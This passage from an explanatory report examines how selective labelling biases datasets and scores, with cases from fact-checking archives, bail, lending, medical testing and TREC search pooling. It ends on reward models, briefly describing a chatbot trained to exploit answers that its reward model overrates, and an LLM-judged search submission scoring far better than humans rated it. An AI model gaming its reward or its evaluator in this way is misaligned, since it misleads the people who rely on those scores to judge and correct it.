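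De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. The records showed whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, but only for referrals that workers had investigated.

The team then altered the data so that the right answer was known. In the altered version, workers investigated only cases that closely resembled those they usually investigated, and no child in a rejected case was later removed from home. The workers were therefore right about every case they rejected. A model trained on the investigated cases nevertheless failed to recognize many of the rejected cases as low-risk. Testing the model on investigated cases alone did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the team added the rejected cases to the test.

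In the unaltered data, the model gave fairly low scores to the referrals that workers had confidently rejected. Missing overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be wrong, but nobody could have known from the investigated cases alone whether this model would be.

### When truth affects the choice

Selection that depends on the truth of a claim is harder to deal with. FactCheck.org, an American fact-checking site, asks speakers for evidence when a statement looks doubtful. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) reports that the site does not mark a statement if the speaker provides sufficient evidence. This lowers the chance that a true claim gets a label and pushes the ratio above 1.

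If the ratio is the same for every kind of claim, the damage is limited. If a desk selects claims by how many people have seen them, then publishes every "false" verdict but only half of its "true" ones, the ratio is 2 for every kind of claim. A model given each claim's reach will assign an 18% chance of falsehood to claims whose true chance is 10%, and 67% to claims whose true chance is 50%. Its scores are all too high but still rank the claims correctly, which is enough for a platform that only wants to send the most doubtful posts to a human reviewer.

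Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, explain that when selection depends only on the label, logistic regression gets its baseline wrong but still learns the right weight for each property. The same is true if the chance of selection is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the recorded properties and one that depends on the label, as with the imaginary desk. Epidemiologists rely on this result when they recruit more sick people than a random sample would contain. It holds only approximately when the model is slightly misspecified, and may fail if the model is badly misspecified.

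The scores can put claims in the wrong order when the ratio differs between kinds of claim, as it does between prominent and obscure speakers in the invented example. This seems likely in real fact-checking too. A desk covering a leaders' debate may check a fairly ordinary statement because a prime minister made it, while an obscure speaker's post probably has to look false before anyone considers checking it. If so, the ratio is higher for obscure speakers, and a model will learn to overestimate the chance that their claims are false.

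Fact-checkers can produce the same effect without considering truth, if they choose claims by something that the dataset leaves out. In another invented case, 10% of claims are false. Accounts with a history of hoaxes post 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. A desk checks 20% of the claims from those accounts and 2% of all others. It therefore checks 7.4% of false claims and 3.8% of true ones, a ratio of nearly 2. If the dataset omits the account history, a model will learn that 18% of claims are false.

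No amount of such data would reveal the mistake. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that, without outside data or further assumptions, P(false | x) can be recovered from selected data only if selection is independent of the label once x is known. Part of their proof constructs two worlds that generate identical data. For example, in one world half of all claims are false, and fact-checkers label 30% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. In the other, three quarters of all claims are false, and fact-checkers label 20% of claims at random. In both worlds, they label 20% of all claims, and 75% of the labeled claims are false.

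The same ambiguity applies to the dataset that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe, in which about 95% of claims carried the label "misinformation". If half of all circulating claims deserved that label, fact-checkers and dataset builders together must have been 19 times as likely to select such a claim as any other. If one in ten did, they must have been 171 times as likely, and the dataset is equally consistent with both cases.

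Outside data can help even when it contains no verdicts. In the hoax example, 25% of claims from accounts with a history of hoaxes are false, as are 8% of claims from other accounts. Within each group, whether a claim is checked doesn't depend on whether it is true, so these rates are the same among checked claims as among all claims. If outside data shows that hoax accounts post 12% of all claims, we can weight the two rates by each group's share and get the correct overall rate of 10%. This requires the account history of the unchecked claims but not their truth. Bareinboim and colleagues give general conditions under which such a calculation works. But if editors chose claims by instinct, there may be nothing like account history to look up.

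### How the test scores go wrong

A test set drawn from the same archive has the same distortions. In the invented example with prominent and obscure speakers, 59% of checked claims are false, compared with 10% of all claims. Anyone who used the archive to estimate how much misinformation people encounter would overestimate it almost sixfold.

Selective labeling also distorts calibration. A model is calibrated when, for example, 57% of the claims it scores as 57% likely to be false are actually false. A model that gives 57% to every claim by a prominent speaker and 100% to every claim by an obscure one is perfectly calibrated on the checked claims. But across all 10,000 claims, its average score is 91%, about nine times the true rate of false claims.

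A cautious platform might flag only claims that score above 90%. Every such claim in the archive is false, so this rule would make no errors on the test. In use, it would flag all 8,000 claims by obscure speakers, 7,200 of which are true. The test can't reveal these errors because it contains no true claims by obscure speakers.

Selection can also distort the scores of a much better classifier. Suppose a classifier that reads the text catches 80% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones, in both groups and whether or not fact-checkers chose the claim. About 92% of the checked claims it flags are false, but only 47% of all the claims it flags are, because true claims are much more common outside the archive and produce more false alarms. Its accuracy, however, rises from 84% on checked claims to 89% on all claims. An archive can therefore make a classifier look better by one measure and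 worse by another. In practice, the catch and clearance rates would probably differ between checked and unchecked claims too, since the claims fact-checkers choose aren't typical in how hard they are to classify.

Selective labeling is especially likely to distort comparisons between groups. In lending, the "known good-bad" approach means training and testing a model only on applicants the lender approved. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that evaluating a model on the wrong population can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness. Liu and colleagues cite research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both accuracy and fairness among all applicants. The invented archive is an extreme case. It can't be used to compare how often the classifier wrongly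 flags obscure and prominent speakers, because the rate for obscure speakers can't be calculated.

### Jailed defendants and skipped claims

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to compare an algorithm's predictions of who would fail to return to court with judges' decisions about whom to release on bail. Outcomes are known only for the released defendants, who are not a random sample because judges try to release people who will come back. Judges may also act on things the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

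In the odds formula, the "label" is whether a defendant fails to return, and release takes the place of checking. If judges have any skill, defendants who would fail to return are less likely to be released than others with the same record, so the ratio is below 1 and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of the rest. This bias is the opposite of the one in fact-checking archives, because fact-checkers tend to label claims they suspect, while judges create labels by releasing people they trust.

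Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks these defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If fewer of the remaining defendants fail to return than among the stricter judge's releases, the algorithm has done better. The comparison is valid only if the judges faced similar defendants, and the method can't be used to evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

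D'Amour met a similar limit when he advised a company that made small loans. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that a human officer had approved and an algorithm would have refused, but he had no outcomes for applicants whom the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only calculate a range for how the algorithm compares with the officers, and the range gets wider as the share of these refused applicants grows. The analyst also can't fill in the missing outcomes from similar-looking borrowers without bias, because the officers' impressions of applicants go unrecorded.

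Recent work has not removed this limit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that judges' release decisions and borrowers' decisions to accept loan offers probably depend on private information that the data do not fully capture. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that labels are missing at random and that overlap holds, and reports ranges where a decision maker may have known more than the dataset records.

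Choosing a claim to fact-check doesn't change whether it is true, whereas jailing a defendant prevents the behavior that a model is supposed to predict. An editor's opinion of a post about a water company, for example, doesn't affect whether the company doubled its fluoride dose. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of the labels used to train decision-making algorithms, accordingly treats labels from human annotators as independent of earlier decisions.

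A claim that one desk skips can also get a verdict from another desk, whereas two judges can't both decide whether to release the same defendant before trial. Fact-checkers' choices vary enough for this to be useful. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* describes a dataset built from the choices of nine fact-checking sources, in which only one of 880 sentences was selected by all nine. Verdicts on skipped claims would also let researchers estimate the ratio in the odds formula instead of assuming it.

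Some skipped claims become impossible to check, for example because a user deletes the only copy of a video or the only witness to an event dies. Evidence can also appear after a claim has spread, so a later investigator may reach a verdict that nobody could have justified at the time. A researcher who labels skipped claims later therefore has to decide whether the evaluator should predict what was true or what a fact-checker could have established when the claim spread.

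## What gaps have been measured in models trained on fact-checks?

Researchers rarely have verdicts on the claims that fact-checkers skipped, so most look for gaps indirectly, by examining which features of a claim a model relies on or by testing the model on items unlike its training data.

### Celebrity names as a sign of unreliable news

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) studied FakeNewsNet, a collection of news articles with labels from fact-checking sites. One of these sites, GossipCop, investigates stories about celebrities and entertainment, according to Murayama's (2021) survey of fake news datasets.

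The team first trained a simple model whose only input was which words appear in a headline. The words most strongly associated with unreliable news included "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "trump", while those associated with reliable news included "season", "awards" and "the". This model classified about 78% of articles correctly. A model built on BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text, used the whole article as well as the headline and classified only 81% correctly.

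Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to how fact-checking sites choose stories. Most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities, while reliable sources mentioned celebrities less often. If a false story about Brad Pitt is much more likely to enter the dataset than an accurate one, a model will learn to treat his name as evidence of falsehood.

The study did not test the model on an ordinary sample of celebrity news, so we don't know how many accurate stories it would have flagged. Celebrity gossip may also be less reliable than other news, which could explain part of the pattern. Some labels in FakeNewsNet look wrong. One article labeled "unreliable" only collected celebrities' reactions to an attack in New York, each with its source tweet.

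The same paper reports a much larger gap on another dataset, NELA, but editorial selection did not cause it. NELA takes articles directly from news outlets and labels each one with its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses outlets. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, scored 96.9% when tested on a random sample of the dataset, but averaged 80.4% on articles from outlets that were absent from training. The latter score ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five runs, depending on which outlets the team held back.

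To find out why, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the outlets, so that they no longer reflected reliability, and retrained the model. It still scored 95.0% on a random test sample, which it could only have done by recognizing each outlet and remembering its arbitrary rating. The drop from 96.9% to 80.4% therefore shows that the model had memorized outlets. It also shows how well an ordinary test set can hide a weakness, but it is not evidence about which stories fact-checkers choose.

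### Unchecked sentences as negative examples

Newsrooms can sort claims with models that predict which ones are check-worthy. In several datasets for this task, the gap is in the labels. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes one that covers debates and speeches from the 2016 US presidential campaign. It labels a sentence check-worthy if FactCheck.org checked it, and not check-worthy otherwise. According to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, 282 of the dataset's 8,946 sentences, or about 3%, are labeled check-worthy.

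Many of the other 97% are opinions or pleasantries, but some are claims that FactCheck.org had no time to check, and others are claims it left unmarked because the speaker could support them. A model trained on this dataset learns to treat all of them as not worth checking.

Check-worthy labels also vary by speaker. In a larger 2019 version of the dataset, Donald Trump spoke 44% of the sentences but 69% of the check-worthy ones. Ben Carson, Jeb Bush, Chris Christie and Rand Paul spoke 564 sentences between them, and none was labeled check-worthy. At Hillary Clinton's rate, about 14 would have been. Fact-checkers favor prominent speakers, and these four lost the Republican nomination, though they may also have said less that was worth checking.

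Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, found two very similar sentences with opposite labels in the same document. The statement that "our unemployment rate is the lowest it's been in so many decades" is labeled "not check-worthy", while the statement that new "unemployment claims are near the lowest we've seen in almost half a century" is labeled "check-worthy". The sentences cite different statistics, so a fact-checker may have had a reason to prefer the second. But the dataset doesn't record the reason, and a model can't infer it from the text.

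Wright and Augenstein then asked two experts to relabel the 100 political statements that their model ranked as most check-worthy. Only about a third of the statements that the experts considered check-worthy had that label in the dataset. The figure was 83% for a similar set from Wikipedia and 87% for one from Twitter, where journalists had labeled the tweets specifically to train models. Part of this difference arises because the experts counted any checkable assertion about the world, a broader definition than a newsroom's. Still, the result supports treating unmarked sentences as unlabeled rather than negative, as positive-unlabeled learning does.

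Arslan and colleagues avoided the problem by paying people, most of them students, to label every sentence of five words or more that candidates spoke in general-election presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. The labelers judged whether the public would want to know if each sentence was true, so a negative label means that someone read the sentence and decided it wasn't check-worthy. They considered about 24% of sentences check-worthy, roughly eight times the share in the FactCheck.org dataset. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two datasets cover different speeches and use different labeling criteria.

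### Shortcuts and missing context

Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 closely. In one test, they trained a simple model on only the 40 most frequent words in a dataset. They scored it by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the true and false categories, so random guessing gets about 50%.

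A test of how well frequent words alone predict labels flagged 6 of 26 claim datasets and 6 of 8 collections of longer texts. In TruthSeeker2023, a large set of tweets, these words gave a score of 67%. All 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labeled "false", as are 99.6% of those that mention Biden, compared with 37% of those that mention Trump. A model trained on these tweets could learn to label any claim about Harris as false.

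Dates can provide a similar shortcut. Thibault and colleagues tested a model on Twitter16, a dataset of rumors that draws on Snopes. They gave the model only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which roughly indicate its date, and it scored 96%. A model can score this high without understanding the claims when the true and false examples come from different periods.

Editorial selection is only one cause of these shortcuts. CoAID, a dataset about COVID-19, takes its false items from experts' verdicts but counts other items as true because of where they appeared. A model can then learn to tell the two kinds of source apart. Fact-checkers publish so few true claims that dataset builders have a reason to look for them elsewhere. In FakeCovid, fewer than 1% of claims are true. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) reports that 90% of the claims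 its team collected were false. The team chose equal numbers of true and false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, but could find only 30 true claims for 2024. Balancing a dataset this way corrects the proportions, but its true claims are still ones that fact-checkers considered worth investigating.

Several datasets built directly from fact-checks passed the keyword test, including LIAR, which comes from PolitiFact, and one from Snopes. In LIAR, the frequent words predicted verdicts worse than random guessing did. So a crude shortcut like the celebrity names isn't inevitable. But the test can only find patterns among the claims a dataset contains, so a dataset with no posts by ordinary users could still pass.

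A more common problem was claims whose text doesn't give enough information to judge them. Eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and each found that at least half were impossible to judge without looking something up. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter of the claims were impossible to judge even with a web search. One claim says that COVID-19 cases are going up because testing is going up, which could be true in one place and month and false in another. The experts agreed only 77% of the time, but many datasets had poor results even when the team resolved every disagreement in the dataset's favor.

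Fact-checkers usually know who made a claim and when, but the dataset may contain only the claim itself. Without that context, a model's best guess depends on how often claims in the dataset are false and which topics and tones go with falsehood there. These patterns partly reflect what fact-checkers chose to check, so missing context makes the model more dependent on editorial selection.

Ambiguity can also make a model look worse than it is. Thibault and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which GPT-4, with access to web search, disagreed with PolitiFact's verdict. They judged GPT-4's reasoning valid in 55 and wrong in 30, with the other 15 open to interpretation. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the statement didn't mention the video and would have been true on its own.

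### Do language models escape the problem?

A modern language model learns from far more than fact-checks, so it may know a great deal about topics that fact-checkers ignore, and it might have fewer blind spots than a classifier trained on fact-checks alone. But this is hard to establish because researchers mostly test language models on claims that fact-checkers chose to check.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, ran one of the largest tests, with 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. They first removed claims that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified as impossible to verify from the text, which was over a fifth of those gathered. They then had five models label each remaining claim true or false, or give no verdict.

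GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of claims. The 73% must refer to the claims it did judge, so it gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all claims. GPT-3.5 scored 69% and gave no verdict on 17%. All five models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but such scores are still hard to interpret.

One difficulty is that false claims outnumber true ones in X-Fact, the older of the two collections that Saju and colleagues combined. According to Thibault and colleagues, about 60% of its claims are labeled false and 30% true, with the rest mixed or unknown. Saju and colleagues counted partly false claims as false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right about two thirds of the time on X-Fact. GPT-3.5 was roughly as accurate on claims from before its training cutoff.

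Most claims in newer test sets are also refuted. AVeriTeC is a widely used collection of 5,783 claims from fact-checking websites, according to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims and notes that always answering "refuted" would score 66% on it. A model that scored 75% on this sample would beat that constant answer by nine points.

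The models in the multilingual study also did unexpectedly better on newer claims. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66% on claims from before its training cutoff to 80% on later ones, and GPT-4o's from 73% to 80%. If the models had relied on memorized published verdicts, their accuracy should have fallen. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may judge claims partly by tone and plausibility, that OpenAI may have updated its models after the official cutoff, and that some later claims concern earlier events.

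Editorial selection could also have contributed. The newer claims come from ClaimReview, where most ratings are false or misleading. If fewer of the newer claims are true, a model that leans toward "false" will score higher on them without judging any better. The experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, because a general lean toward "false" could not help GPT-4o-mini in that experiment, and the model did much worse where it reported no factual basis.

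But language models do not always lean toward "false". Saju and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and others in which ChatGPT, tested on 12,784 fact-checked statements, was more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

All five models in the multilingual study also did better on claims that sounded like opinions than on those stated as facts. GPT-4o scored 79% on the opinion-like claims and 65% on the factual ones. Saju and colleagues think the models rely more on tone than on factual knowledge. If so, the advantage may be smaller outside the fact-check archive. Fact-checkers probably choose an opinionated post because something in it looks wrong, so an opinionated tone may go with falsehood more often in the claims they check than in other claims.

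How much access to evidence helps a model depends on what the evidence is. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested language models on claims that PolitiFact had checked. They found that the models needed curated context to check claims reliably, even when they could reason and search the web. If that context includes a fact-checker's account of the same claim, the model mainly has to find the right article and read it correctly. Such context is useful when an old rumor comes back, but it would not help with the fluoride post, because nobody has written an article about it.

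### Knowing a verdict and judging a claim

A language model can judge a fact-checked claim correctly because it memorized the fact-check, because it learned the underlying facts, or because the claim resembles claims that fact-checkers have rated false. Only knowledge of the facts, or the ability to find them, would help much with a claim that nobody has checked. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these three reasons, but some test designs can.

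An obvious design is to use claims made after the model's training ended, but *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that even recent datasets predate the training cutoffs of the models it tests. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025, after the tested models' cutoffs. The models could still reproduce much of what some of the fact-checks said, because the claims were about historical events or established policies. Using later claims does prevent a model from remembering the verdict itself, unless fact-checkers had already covered an earlier version of the claim.

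Another approach is to hide details that could trigger a memory. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) masks the names in 2,554 claims and measures how much a model's performance drops. Masking also removes information that any reader would need, so the team ran the same test on an older model whose training ended before the events. That model could not have remembered the outcomes, so its drop shows how much the missing information matters. Any further drop in the newer model suggests that it had been relying on memory.

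This experiment also shows that overall accuracy can hide changes in performance on each type of claim. Masking the names changed accuracy by only about three percentage points because the model's performance moved in opposite directions on supported and refuted claims, and 68% of the claims were refuted. In a hypothetical case, if masking lowered the share of supported claims a model recognized by 20 points and raised the share of refuted claims it recognized by 5 points, its accuracy would fall by only three points.

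Separate scores for true claims are valuable, especially for a platform where most posts are true. But the true claims in fact-checkers' archives tend to be surprising or to come from prominent people, so a model's performance on them may be quite different from its performance on ordinary claims, such as a remark about bus fares.

Researchers can also write claims that no fact-checker has seen. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) generates them from tables of data, so they have no published verdicts for a model to have memorized. To test what a language model had already learned, the team hid a value in each claim and prompted the model to fill it in. The model gave the exact value for only about 2% of claims. In a follow-up test of what it had learned, the team used only true claims, because a model can label a false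 claim false without having learned the right answer.

A test built from generated claims doesn't depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to check, but it does depend on the choices of whoever picked the tables and wrote the generator. A precise statement about a figure in a table is very different from what people write in a neighborhood group. A system that does well on such claims can use evidence, but it may still judge rumors poorly.

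The other tests of language models described here use claims that fact-checkers chose, so they cannot measure error on the claims that fact-checkers left out. Using new claims, masking names and scoring true claims separately help show how a model reaches its answers, but not how often it would be wrong about posts like the one on fluoride. The model could do better on unchecked posts, since many everyday claims are easy to judge, or worse, since local claims often leave little evidence online. To find out, someone would have to investigate a sample of the claims fact-checkers passed over and compare the results with the model's answers.

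## How large was the error where the missing labels were later filled in?

In web search, medicine and lending, researchers have sometimes obtained the missing labels, or a usable substitute, and could see how far off the original scores were.

### Search engines and the documents nobody judged

Researchers compare search engines on test collections, which consist of documents, a list of topics to search for, and human judgments about which documents are relevant to each topic. With a million documents and 50 topics, complete judgments would take 50 million decisions. TREC, a series of workshops that has run since 1992, uses a shortcut called pooling:

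1. Each team runs its system on every topic and submits a ranked list of documents.
2. For each topic, the organizers merge the top documents from the lists, often the first 100 from each, into a pool.
3. Human assessors judge every document in the pool.
4. The organizers count every document outside the pool as irrelevant and score the systems.

The last step can underrate a system that did not contribute to the pool. Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a topic and four are relevant, but the older systems found only two of those four. Nobody has judged the other two, so they count as irrelevant, and the new system's measured precision is 20% instead of 40%.

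Zobel (1998) devised a way to estimate this penalty. An analyst scores a system, deletes the relevant documents that only this system contributed to the pool, and scores it again. The drop in score estimates how much the system would have lost if it had not contributed to the pool. The drop averaged 0.5% on one early TREC collection and 2.2% on another, about as much as scores change when a different person judges the documents. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable, but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

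Larger collections turned out to be more vulnerable to errors from missing labels. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) examined AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles with a pool drawn from 50 submissions. Most systems gave a lot of weight to the words in a topic's title. Buckley's own submission instead built its queries from terms that were common in articles already judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other submission had found. Without those 405, its score fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of 24%. The next largest loss for any submission was 12%.

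Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to words from the topic titles. A typical title word appeared in about 72% of AQUAINT's relevant documents, against 59% in the older collection, which used the same topics. As a collection grows, more of its documents contain the title words. Those documents fill the top of every list and keep other relevant documents out of the pool.

Zobel's test can miss this kind of bias. If every system favors title words, the documents that only one system finds will also contain those words, so deleting those documents changes little.

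| Collection | Documents | Average change in Zobel's test | Relevant documents containing a typical title word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 0.8% | 69% |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 1.8% | 85% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 3.2% | 72% |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25,000,000 | 9.6% | 89% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25,000,000 | 3.9% | 90% |

The 2005 terabyte collection did almost as well on the test as AQUAINT, although its pools covered a far smaller share of its documents. A high figure in the last column doesn't prove bias, since web pages may repeat title words more often. Buckley and colleagues checked the small web collection by judging 15 more documents per topic, and found less than one new relevant document per topic on average. For the terabyte collections, they had only circumstantial evidence. TREC's 2006 terabyte track then added judgments on a random sample of documents, and Soboroff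 (2007) reports that these ranked the systems "somewhat differently than the pool".

In pooling, unjudged relevant documents can only lower the score of a system that didn't contribute to the pool, so if that system still beats a contributor, the result holds. Comparisons among contributors should also be fair.

### Language models as substitute assessors

Language models can now judge the documents that people never reached. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge every document that any of 11 search systems returned on four collections. To see what errors pooling would have caused, they deleted the judgments of documents that only one family of systems had found and counted those documents as irrelevant. They repeated this for each family, which reversed the order of 19 pairs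 of systems in total. Restoring the deleted judgments corrected all 19, but this may have been guaranteed if the same judgments also defined the correct order.

Their comparison with human judgments is more informative. When systems were ranked by a standard measure of their top ten results, the correlation between the model-based and human-based rankings ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. It was lowest on a collection about COVID-19, which had by far the most complete human judgments. That collection also covers specialized medical research, so we can't tell whether the subject or the completeness explains the lower correlation. Recall, the share of relevant documents a system found, was also 17% to 39% lower under the model's judgments than under human ones. The drop was similar for all the systems, so it distorted their scores more than their order. *NormasTCU* (2026), an evaluation on a Brazilian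 Portuguese dataset, found that language models lean toward calling documents relevant. It concluded that their judgments are usable for some rankings but inadequate for those based on precision or recall in the top ten.

Filling in missing labels with a model can even be worse than leaving them missing. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, kept human judgments for each system's top three documents and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge the rest of the pool. They measured how well the combined labels preserved conclusions about which systems really differ, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the model saw examples of relevant documents, its labels raised agreement from 0.73 to as much as 0.93 on one collection and from 0.76 to 0.88 on another. On TREC-8, which has long documents, agreement was 0.83 with the human labels alone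 and at most 0.73 with the model's labels added. A stronger model might do better.

Otero and Parapar cite work by Charles Clarke and others on a more worrying case, from TREC's 2024 workshop. One team reordered the pooled documents using a language model prompted to act as a relevance judge. The team's submission ranked 5th when another language model judged the results and 28th when people did. A language model used in place of human assessors can therefore share the weaknesses of the system it is supposed to test.

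### Heart patients whom doctors did not test

The electrocardiogram models described earlier did well on patients whose doctors had ordered catheterization but ranked untested patients worse than chance. Schubert and colleagues used records from a hospital emergency department, covering 2,437 visits by catheterized patients and 65,854 by untested ones. About 50% of the catheterized group and 13% of the untested group had a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

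They propose an explanation based on information that doctors have and the model lacks. Unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart, can occur with a normal electrocardiogram. Suppose 5% of patients have it, whatever their electrocardiogram shows. Doctors test nearly everyone whose electrocardiogram is abnormal. Among patients with normal electrocardiograms, they test 60% of those who have unstable angina, because of their symptoms, and 3% of the rest. About half of the tested patients with normal electrocardiograms will then have unstable angina, compared with about 5% of those with abnormal ones. A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal electrocardiogram is a sign of unstable angina. But only about 2% of untested patients with normal electrocardiograms have it.

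The team trained separate models for different diagnoses on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone an invasive examination of their coronary arteries. They then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. With a model for blocked arteries, the rate of serious events rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients with the lowest scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. With a model for unstable angina, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%, so a hospital that used this model to find patients at risk would have put the safest ones first.

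The hidden information that guides doctors may be only part of the explanation. Unstable angina by definition causes no detectable death of heart muscle, so a model trained to recognize it may give low scores to heart attacks, which are more dangerous. The angina model also predicted serious events worse than chance among catheterized patients, with an AUC of 0.40, compared with 0.31 among untested patients.

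The original models were also tested on a different outcome in each group. When the Chongqing models predicted serious events in both groups, the differences were smaller. A model for all the diagnoses together scored 0.57 among catheterized patients and 0.52 among untested ones, and the model for blocked arteries did better among the untested. These models differ from the original ones, and treatment after catheterization may have prevented some events, but the comparison suggests that selection accounts for only part of the original drop. Schubert and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Conor Corbin and others, which found that testing a model only on patients with known labels can substantially misstate its performance in the population where it will be used.

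Some medical datasets treat missing labels as negative, as search collections do, and record every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that unequal testing then biases the labels. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, but doctors test half of the men and a fifth of the women regardless of who is ill, the records will show the disease in 5% of men and 2% of women. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for women and might recommend fewer tests for them.

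### Borrowers accepted at random

Lending allows a cleaner comparison, because a lender can approve some applicants without regard to risk and see who repays. Few lenders do this, since many of these loans are not repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 39,579 applicants using its scoring model, rejected 18,047, and accepted another 1,967 at random without scoring them. Among borrowers approved using the model, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those accepted at random.

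The team trained a model on some of the chosen borrowers, estimated its performance on others, and then measured its actual performance on the random group. The actual AUC was about 0.80, and the estimates were typically off by 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues describe such estimates as overoptimistic, and an overestimate of that size would make a fairly good model look excellent, with an AUC of 0.92. The team also estimated what share of loans would go bad if the lender approved only the 20% to 40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk. The actual share was about 24%, and the estimates were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

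In a simulation, the team could also train a model on all applicants, including those who had been rejected. When the model trained only on accepted applicants was tested on accepted applicants, the results suggested that 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad. The true figure was 21%, and training on everyone would have lowered it by about six points. The missing labels therefore made the model somewhat worse, but they distorted the estimate of its performance much more.

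Monedo's random group may differ from its ordinary applicants in other ways. Monedo approved 69% of the ordinary applicants in the data, so even if every rejected applicant had failed to repay, the overall rate of failure would have been 58%, below the random group's 66%. The paper gives Monedo's past approval rate as 20% to 40%, so the data may leave out many rejected applicants. The random group may also come from a different period, and if so, some of the error would be due to changing conditions rather than selection.

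### What carries over to fact-checks and preferences

In all three fields, the unlabeled items differed from the labeled ones in ways that affected the score. But the error ranged from under 1% in some search collections to a completely reversed risk ranking, so none of these figures can serve as an estimate for fact-checking.

The mechanism that Schubert and colleagues propose could operate in a newsroom. An editor may check a sensational post because of its wording alone, but probably checks a bland one only after a tip or for some other reason outside the text. If such tips are usually right, most of the bland claims in the archive will be false, and a classifier that reads only the text could learn to distrust ordinary language. No study described here has tested this. The lending result applies here in reverse, as the bail result did, because lenders label the applicants they trust.

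Search is the closest parallel to the preference data used to train reward models. The documents in a pool come from the systems that took part, and the answers that people compare come from whichever chatbots the developers chose. A newer chatbot that writes differently is like Buckley's submission if it had arrived after the judging. But a reward model scores unfamiliar answers by extending what it learned from other answers, rather than counting them as bad. It can therefore err in either direction, and a chatbot trained on its scores may benefit from answers that the reward model overrates. Gaps in preference data are easier to fill than a lender's, because developers can show people the new answers and ask which they prefer.

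## Do reward models inherit such gaps, and what happens when a model is trained against them?

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, so it can have a blind spot wherever people weren't shown the relevant comparison. A misinformation classifier's blind spot matters only when a post happens to fall into it, but training a chatbot on a reward model's scores pushes the chatbot toward any answers that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

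### How choices become scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. A person reads a prompt x and two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that

P(a chosen over b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

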